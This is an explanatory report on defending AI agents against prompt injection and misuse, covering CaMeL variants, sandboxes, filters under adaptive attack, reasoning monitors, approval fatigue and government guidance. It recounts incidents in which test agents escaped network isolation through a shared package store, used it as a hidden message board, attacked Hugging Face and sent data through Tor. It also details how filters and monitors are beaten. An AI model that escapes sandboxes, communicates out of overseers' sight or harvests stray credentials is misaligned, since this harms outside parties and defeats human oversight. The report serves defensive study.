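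Fixed plans are harder to write for agents that operate a computer through the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepared for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The planner's programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks without CaMeL. With CaMeL, it solved 62 of those (57%) when it could try five plans and any success counted, but 31 (28%) with one plan. The 57% is an upper limit, because a real user may not know which of the five plans worked.

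An agent that prepares for more possibilities also gives an attacker more branches to exploit. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent's usual routine for closing such notices took it to a site the attacker had chosen. They call this attack branch steering. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably stop it.

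### Repairs to CaMeL

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, all running CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. Hostile text in the applicant database passed through two agents without affecting their plans. The main agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

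Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted tool has this weakness if users can ask for one agent's results to be included in a request to another. Their fix sends data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't see. No attacks succeeded with the fix in place. It lowered completion on the 112 tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

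CaMeLoT checks a plan before any tool runs. It can confirm, for example, that a security team's agent always gets approval before it disconnects a computer. If a path through the plan skips the approval, the planner receives that path and generates a new plan. CaMeLoT treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

Other papers question CaMeL's original design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in its defences and finds that some kinds of task are possible only if those defences are relaxed, though it tested only AgentDojo's banking tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is hard to analyse for hidden information flows and suggests a language built for security.

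### A request for an unfamiliar tool

Suppose a company's research agent is comparing public studies of battery wear with the company's own test results. It has read many web pages and can open the folder of results. One study's data is in a format the agent's tools can't read, and a forum post recommends a free converter that the agent has never used.

| Control | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
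| Approved list or vetted directory | Refused if the converter isn't listed, or delayed until someone reviews it |
| Signature | Permitted if the publisher signed it, even if the publisher is hostile |
| Pinned version | No effect until someone reviews a version, after which later versions are refused |
| Trial run | Delayed while the converter runs on a sample file with fake passwords |
| Progent | Delayed until someone approves the wider policy, which can limit the files the agent passes to the converter but not what the converter's code opens |
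| Temporary permission | Permitted for one conversion, though withdrawing it can't undo a theft |
| Separate identity | Permitted, but the converter gets the agent's access instead of the employee's |
| Logged-out browsing | Permitted, but the download site can't use the employee's logins |
| Rule of Two | Permitted if the agent and converter can't change or send anything outside the task, and supervised otherwise |
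| CaMeL | Refused, because the converter isn't in the plan |

No single control is satisfactory. The converter needs only the public study, not the company's results, so the operator could run it in a separate session with no private data or network access and return only columns of numbers to the research agent. A hostile converter could still falsify the numbers, but it would have no private data to steal and could not send the agent instructions as text.

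### When nobody could have foreseen the need

A plan fixed in advance is safest because nothing the agent reads can change it. But an agent usually asks for a new tool because something it has read shows the plan was incomplete. Alice's email is an extreme case, since the user doesn't know the steps and the agent has to learn them from the email. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that designs like CaMeL have fundamental difficulty with such tasks.

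They also argue that many tasks are more predictable than they look, and their results partly support this. Planning for cookie notices and failed clicks raised one agent's success rate on 60 tasks from 18% to 58%, with three plans allowed. But the planner can prepare only for situations it anticipates, and it can't call a tool it has no information about. CaMeL also requires the format of a tool's output in advance, which an agent may not have for a tool it has just found.

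Another approach, used by a system called Fides, is to plan one step at a time while hiding the tools' outputs from the planner. On the same 60 tasks, Fides solved 33% with one attempt and 67% within five, compared with 42% and 65% for CaMeL. It used 29.6 times as much text as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as much.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent change its plan freely but protects the data and the final action. The agent receives short summaries and reference numbers instead of the full contents of private documents. A separate program carries out only actions that exactly match a request the policy approved. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, the system cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.64%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. Its guarantee is weaker than CaMeL's because an attacker can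 still steer the agent towards a harmful action that the policy allows.

Progent lets the plan widen if someone approves. Only a small share of updates needed approval in its tests, but an agent that often looks for new tools would probably need it more often. The protection also depends on the approver's judgement.

The most promising approach for agents that expand their own inputs and tools is to set fixed limits in advance instead of a fixed plan. An operator who can't predict which tool an agent will need can still forbid any session from combining untrusted text, customer records and a way to send data out. This will block some legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code into a public project, which would need an exception from the owner.

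Such limits also depend on knowing what each tool can do. If someone wrongly labels a tool as unable to communicate externally, adding it could give an agent the forbidden combination without anyone noticing. Unfamiliar tools are the most likely to be mislabelled, so the cautious default is to assume that a new tool has all three of Meta's properties until someone shows otherwise.

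## Tests of isolation, monitoring and human approval

Limits on which tools and sources an agent may add will sometimes fail, and the agent will then use a hostile tool or page. The operator can still isolate the agent to confine the damage, monitor for signs of it, or have a person approve what the agent does next. Researchers have run large tests of monitoring and approval, but most of the evidence on isolation comes from incidents.

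### Sandboxes and egress control

A sandbox's limits apply no matter what an attacker persuades the model to try. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why these limits must cover both files and network addresses. An agent that can reach any address can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file may be able to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

In Claude Code, the operating system enforces these limits on shell commands and any programs they start. Traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests to approved addresses and prompts the user about new ones. This is a form of egress control, which restricts the outside addresses a system may send data to. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar network policy for the company's own use of Codex, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted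 ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. In the web version of Claude Code, the user's credentials for the code-hosting service stay outside the sandbox. The proxy checks what the agent is trying to do, such as whether it is changing only the agreed branch, before attaching the real credential. A hijacked agent has no credentials to steal, though it can still write bad code to that branch.

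Anthropic warns that any permitted connection can leak data the agent can read, and that a sandbox can't protect a project the agent is allowed to change. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands, like Codex's sandbox, doesn't cover MCP servers, which run directly on the user's machine. An agent that adds a server may therefore add a component its sandbox doesn't restrict, unless the operator isolates the whole Claude Code process. Anthropic doesn't compare attack success rates with and without the sandbox, so the case for the sandbox rests on its design.

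### Services that isolated agents share

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access. They could reach Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally so that agents could install software without contacting public registries. But Artifactory itself was connected so that it could fetch packages, and OpenAI says it became the agents' main route to the internet.

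If an agent can reach a service that has internet access, a flaw in the service may let the agent reach the internet too. A shared service can also let agents communicate when they are supposed to work separately. The agents didn't need a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the store, which they used to leave files for each other. Fixing every bug in the store would have closed the route to the internet, but the agents could still have communicated.

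Operators therefore need to scrutinize a package store as closely as an internet connection. They have to check where the store can connect, what agents can send through it, and whether one agent can read what another has written.

After the store failed in early July, OpenAI closed only the routes it knew about. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions it had identified and restricted the requests agents could make. It resumed the evaluations on July 7, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and built a new message board.

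### What OpenAI and AISI changed

After discovering the breach, OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from the affected research sandboxes and later removed the package store from them. Under its new rules, high-risk code has to run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. These workloads are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific needs. Two separate layers of controls enforce the network limits, and OpenAI is adding safeguards to stop a workload from changing its own limits.

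A second layer of defense helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If two layers each failed 1 time in 100, they would fail together 1 time in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 100 if the same flaw defeated both.

In AISI's case, the sandbox held, but AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. It is now building finer network controls into its hacking exercises and requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These checks matter for security because tasks that seemed impossible contributed to both incidents.

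Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that OpenAI relied too much on an assessment made at the start of the test. He says that each new capability an agent acquires should prompt a reassessment of what the agent can do and whether it should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Egress rules already provide part of this check when they block an agent from connecting to an unfamiliar address, but they won't detect a new tool that uses only approved connections.

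### Filters under adaptive attack

Many input filters that check text for planted instructions are small models trained on known attacks and harmless text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, including four filters, against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers included programs that revised their attacks after seeing the results, and more than 500 people in an online competition.

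The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The table gives the rates, in percent, for the defences meant to stop injection in agents. A blank cell means that Nasr and colleagues give no comparable figure for fixed attacks in their discussion.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | As low as 1 | Above 95 |
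| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1 | Above 95 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 2 | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | | Above 90 |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | | 71 |
| MELON | Checks whether the agent makes the same tool calls without the user's request | | 76 |

The success rate of attacks against MELON rose to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively found a successful attack for every scenario.

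These attackers had ample computing power, and the program attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score. A stranger publishing a web page usually lacks these advantages. The rates therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often a filter will fail in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues still call filters "useful—but limited" because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Google's survey found that most malicious injections on the public web were unsophisticated.

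Better training may not be enough to fix filters, because many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful. A filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many ordinary messages.

### Checking actions instead of text

Later tests suggest that checks outside the model hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attempts by an automated attacker to extract secrets from models in nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attempts. But the task suits this defence because the operator knows which secrets to look for, whereas nobody can list harmful actions as completely.

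*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with a cheap, automated, adaptive attacker. Five of them had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on an agent running GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attacker regained some success against four of the five, and only Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, still kept the rate near zero. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that defences that check actions have also been tested mostly against fixed attacks, so it is too early to be confident in them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found in November that adaptive testing for agents that browse the web was still limited in scope.

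Claude Code's auto mode has a filter that adds a warning to tool results that look like an injection, and a classifier that checks the agent's actions using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the tool results to keep hostile text away from the classifier, and the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. But this also means the classifier can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

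The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Auto mode had little room to improve the Claude results, since the average success rate without it was only 0.09%. Automatic review in Codex cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, which their developers had optimised against an older Claude model. Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker had got past Anthropic's filters at least once in nearly every coding scenario.

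### Logs and alerts

A log records what an agent did, such as the tools it called and the files it changed. It lets investigators reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself. An anomaly alert notifies someone when activity is unusual. The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural place for logging and monitoring because the agent's actions pass through it.

AISI discovered its incident on July 28, when general network monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found its malicious code proposal. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25. Unusual traffic, rather than the fake identities or the malicious code, triggered the alert, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now introducing one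 that can block actions as well as flag them.

On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents on ExploitGym that were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI took the store offline after another alert on July 5. It didn't stop the evaluations until an alert on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access.

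On June 27, responders had already found the right activity, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. OpenAI needed clearer rules about what to do next. It now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It aims to send the page within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

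### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A reasoning monitor, usually another model, checks an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to bypass security. It may reveal a plan before the agent acts, unlike an alert about network traffic.

OpenAI had reasoning monitors on many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations in the Hugging Face incident. In August, OpenAI said the monitoring system it had since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

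This is plausible, because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But before the test, OpenAI had studied the same incident and improved its monitor's ability to catch that kind of behaviour. The monitor could therefore do well on this test and still miss an attack that looks different. A stronger test would freeze the monitor, run it on incidents its developers had not studied, and count the false alerts too.

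Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, used a better design in its test of auto mode. It gave Anthropic some successful attacks to learn from, then tested the improved classifier on attacks Anthropic had not had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were synthetic, so the 7% doesn't measure how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in real use.

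An earlier alert would also have needed a better response than the one in June. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the Centre for European Policy (cep), argues that a warning sign is hard to use across millions of runs because so many of the matches will be false. It points out that the first signs staff could act on came from infrastructure data, not from the agents' reasoning. It also cites research in which models' reasoning mostly disclosed less than 20% of what the researchers were looking for, so an innocent-looking explanation is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

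OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its Astra-class models, it requires them in every workload that involves tools.

Monitors can also read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text, which might reveal something its written reasoning leaves out. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating this activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites earlier work in which adaptive attackers defeated some similar detectors.

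### Counting false alarms

A monitor with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because hostile actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are hostile. A monitor that catches 90% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will catch 9 hostile actions and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are real. A person who took a minute to review each alert would need almost 17 hours to get through one day's alerts.

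If the monitor caught all 10 hostile actions, the share of its alerts that are real would rise only to 1.0%. For half of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 11,000 harmless actions.

Anthropic's classifier reduces false alarms by working in two stages. A fast first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The table applies the company's measured error rates from March 2026 to the same 100,000 actions.

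| Monitor | Hostile actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 9.3 | 8,499 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 400 | 2.0% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but raises the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%. Those miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These cases did not have to involve an attacker, and a hostile action might be easier or harder to catch. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

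The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In that system, most of the 400 false alarms would lead only to a retry. If each one paged a security team, the team would soon start ignoring the alerts.

### How carefully people approve

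Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (93% in Anthropic's March 2026 figures), but this doesn't prove that they have stopped reading them, because most of the prompts are probably for harmless actions. A better test is to insert a dangerous request and see whether anyone notices.

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

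The testers had caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Asking people like them to check everything auto mode allowed would therefore have added little protection while causing many interruptions.

The testers were not protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the setting was equally artificial throughout. However, testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

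Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes, and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

Smaller and more independent studies also found fatigue. In pre-screening for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it gave a script's name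 but not what the script would do. These reports can't show how often review prevented damage, because people seldom report near misses.

An agent that learned from its user's past approvals could make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked, which a permission prompt might never catch.

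### What happens when prompts become rarer

Sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because the agent can run commands freely within the sandbox. Anthropic has not reported whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Automatic review reduces interruptions further. In Codex, a second agent reviews the main agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes who approves the request, but not the main agent's file and network limits. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewer approves around 99% of requests.

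That 99% is even higher than the 97% of Claude Code's prompts that people approved, so approval rates alone don't measure how careful a reviewer is. A careful reviewer must reject the dangerous requests. OpenAI tested this mostly on synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. In preliminary tests on runs from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

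Another option is to narrow each approval. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system called ConLeash, in which "Always Allow" covers only a stated boundary, such as one folder or email domain. Participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, but each permission covered much less. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used simulated approvers and found that limiting the number of prompts helped only partly, because approval protects only against the effects the prompt covers.

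People can still stop an attack that technical controls have missed, as the maintainer did in the AISI incident by refusing the malicious code. That maintainer was reviewing a complete proposal for a project they were responsible for, while Anthropic's testers were dismissing an interruption to another task. Similarly, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

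Some of those users may simply have disliked the plan, and one maintainer's refusal can't establish a success rate. But the contrast is a reason to save human approval for a few important decisions, such as whether an agent may connect to a new server, and to show the person approving what the agent would gain. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

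## What official and industry guidance asks for, and what organisations do

National cybersecurity agencies, the AI industry and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have published non-binding advice on securing agents. They agree that an agent should have no more access than its task needs, but differ on who should decide whether an agent gets a new tool and how much of the risk users should carry.

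### The main documents

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance gives design practices for developers, development practices for developers and vendors, and deployment and daily-use practices for vendors and operators. The two American agencies are CISA, which announced the guidance on May 1 (CISA, 2026), and the NSA, which encourages organisations to adopt it.

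The Frontier Model Forum published its brief a month later and calls it a preliminary overview. The brief divides responsibility more widely, among developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, outside services such as online shops, and users.

NIST has so far mostly gathered opinions and published drafts. In January 2026, its Federal Register notice (2026) requested information on agent security and cited research by NIST staff on hijacked agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply identity standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August, NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, based partly on those responses,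 directly addressed agents that ask for new tools and data.

In the autumn, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported that NIST, CISA and the NSA had listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post on identity, appeared a week later. In November, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) set out a draft vocabulary of attacks and defences for later standards to use. The vocabulary and the February proposal are both drafts, so neither gives a company a finished standard to meet.

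*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework from researchers at a university and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. An organisation that adopts it keeps a register of the risks its agents pose and matches each risk to technical controls. The framework is separate from Singapore's national governance framework for agentic AI.

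OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top-ten list for agentic applications in December 2025. The six agencies and the Forum refer readers to it. The agencies warn that OWASP's earlier list for language models may not cover attacks specific to agents.

| Source | Date | Status | Who should act | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | May 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Developers, vendors and operators | Hypothetical scenarios and a reading list |
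| Frontier Model Forum | June 2026 | Industry brief | Everyone from developers to users | Discussions with experts, and 30 footnotes to research, company and government documents |
| NIST | August 2026 | Blog post | Mainly organisations that deploy agents | Public comments and discussions with industry |
| Khoo and colleagues | December 2025 | Research framework | The organisation that runs the agent | A study or real example for each risk in a draft register |

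Some binding law also applies to AI systems, but Khoo and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act sets out principles without covering specific technical measures. A company must consult the voluntary documents to find out whether its agent may install a package.

### Whether a person must approve each new tool

The six agencies want a person to set an agent's limits before the task starts. They recommend restricting the agent to an approved list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies. They would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Taken strictly, this guidance rules out a general permission such as "install what you need".

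The Forum is more flexible. It describes directories of vetted tools to which users and companies can add their own, and suggests that tools from outside the directory can run in a sandbox before they get real data.

The alternative is to ask the user each time, but NIST warns against relying on this too heavily. Agents in complex workflows often need new data sources and tools, so users get many requests and start to click "allow" without thinking. NIST compares this to a known attack in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the person accepts one. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands after dozens of prompts, which supports the warning. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that some approval steps create an "illusion of oversight".

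An agent's questions can also create a security risk. The Model Context Protocol has a feature for asking the user for more information, and NIST notes that it could be used to ask for a password. The protocol's documentation warns against using it to request sensitive information. A user who is used to answering an agent's questions may not notice a request for information they shouldn't share.

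NIST mentions "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of approval prompts. The user approves the agent's intended actions together instead of one at a time. But like CaMeL's fixed program, a flight plan can't include a tool that nobody foresaw.

The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and having a person also approve high-stakes ones. This works better the more independent the approving agents are. In the OpenAI incident, hundreds of agents running on similar models and seeking the same information encouraged each other to go further. A separate reviewer with its own instructions, like the one in Codex, is a better way to apply this advice, although it could also be deceived if it reads the same hostile page.

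The research agent that wanted a free file converter from a forum post shows how the guidance differs. Under the agencies' advice, the agent would have to wait until the operator had reviewed the converter and put it on the list. Under the Forum's advice, the employee could add it, preferably after a trial in a sandbox. NIST's post doesn't forbid asking the employee, but it implies that the company shouldn't depend on the answer if the agent asks many such questions a day.

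Khoo and colleagues start by assessing the capabilities a tool gives an agent, such as searching the internet or running code, because tools are too numerous and change too quickly for separate rules. Several search tools may provide the same capability, and a single MCP server for GitHub provides many. Assessing capabilities makes it easier to notice when an agent gains a new one. But a malicious copy of a tool offers the same capabilities as the original, so the organisation must also check who made it.

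An approved list also needs upkeep, and the agencies don't define "regularly". The copied Paperclip skills became malicious six days after they appeared on a registry, so a weekly check could have come too late if the list didn't specify versions.

### Whether an agent needs its own identity

The six agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and would refuse access to any agent that isn't listed. NIST wants each agent's credentials tied to the person or system that operates it.

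NIST thinks companies can start with existing standards. It names OAuth 2.0, which lets a program use a service with limited permissions and without the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives programs their own identities. Both can already supply credentials that expire quickly and work only for a narrow purpose.

The Frontier Model Forum is less confident and lists identity among the open research questions, because OAuth and similar standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated person or machine. An agent may act for a user, take instructions from another agent and change its plan halfway through. The two positions are compatible, since existing standards can establish which agent is calling and what its credential allows, but they don't settle what the agent should be allowed to do after its plan changes.

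Consumer services such as shops have a harder problem, because they don't control their customers' agents. If a customer gives an agent their password, the service may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says standards bodies are looking at ways to issue agents credentials linked to a user's identity, but that this work is at an early stage.

An agent with its own narrow credentials can still find someone else's. NIST warns that an agent may pick up orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody uses them, and gain privileges through them. The Claude Code agent that searched configuration files for spare tokens did something similar. Organisations that give agents identities therefore also have to find and cancel old passwords and keys, including those that predate the agent.

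The February proposal includes tracking where an agent's data came from but leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. An agent that exchanges messages with strangers' agents on a public site would be partly outside the proposal's scope.

### How much risk the user should carry

The Frontier Model Forum gives users the largest role. It argues that a failure can do more damage when a user has granted more trust and permissions, and that some users are skilled enough to accept more risk than others. It also says that users need help understanding these risks and withdrawing permissions.

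The six agencies address none of their recommended practices specifically to individual users. They want organisations' policies to define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. NIST is closer to the agencies, at least for consumers, and argues that people will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one.

Experiments support the agencies on whether users can judge tools. Dai and colleagues' participants missed the danger, as did most of Anthropic's paid testers. Making users responsible for spotting hostile tools would give them a job most can't do. The Forum's argument is stronger for data, because the user may be the only one who knows that a folder contains medical records, and can often decide not to share it. But the Forum is an association of AI developers, whose members benefit if others share the responsibility.

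### How strong the agreement is

The documents often agree, but they are not independent of each other. The Forum's source for vetted tool directories is a description Anthropic sent to NIST in reply to the January request. NIST's August post draws on public comments, and the agencies and the Forum recommend some of the same outside lists. Their agreement is good evidence of what security specialists currently believe, but weaker evidence that the measures work.

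The guidance also cites stronger evidence for the risks than for the remedies. The Forum refers to Gray Swan's competition, in which attacks succeeded against every model tested. Khoo and colleagues recommend listing only risks that research or real cases support, but expect significant risk to remain after an organisation has applied several controls. The six agencies say that gaps in current tests can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for the agencies' caution about sensitive tasks, but it doesn't show that any particular practice on their long list is worth its cost.

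### What organisations do

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks, but say in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work.

Many organisations may not know which agents they have. TechInformed describes a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems and 65% reported an agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. Token Security, a security vendor, commissioned the survey. The percentages count companies, so a company with one forgotten test agent counts the same as a company with a thousand active unknown agents. The 65% figure doesn't show how serious the incidents were, or how many involved an attacker or a tool that an agent had added. But even if the true share of companies with unknown agents were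 half as high, about two in five would be unable to keep the complete registry that the six agencies recommend.

NIST describes similar habits without giving figures. People commonly give agents their personal or work passwords, and developers often use long-lived keys because that gets an agent working fastest. Many of these keys sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents often run on an employee's computer with all of the employee's access. NIST attributes this to pressure for quick results and notes that companies had the same problems with passwords and keys long before agents.

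Products and incidents from 2026 show some of the same gaps.

| Advice | Documented practice |
|---|---|
| Keep agents to approved tools and versions | OpenClaw loads plugins without strict integrity checks |
| Avoid persuasive or hostile tool descriptions | None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested checks descriptions for hostile instructions |
| Authorise every request as it happens | An audit found that common agent frameworks don't do this by default |
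| Don't share credentials between agents | OpenAI gave its test agents one credential for a package store |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Claude Code and Codex let a second model approve many actions |

These are individual products and cases, so they can't show how many organisations follow the advice. The last row is also less clear-cut than the others. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, but they also recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. In Anthropic's test, its classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. A company that replaced the classifier with human approval of every command might follow the advice more closely but be less safe.

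The shared credential is a plainer failure. In May, the agencies warned about credentials shared by several agents, mainly because an attacker could steal them. In July, OpenAI's agents used their shared credential to leave messages for each other, which required no theft. Both OpenAI and AISI made their main changes to internet access only after their agents had acted against outsiders.
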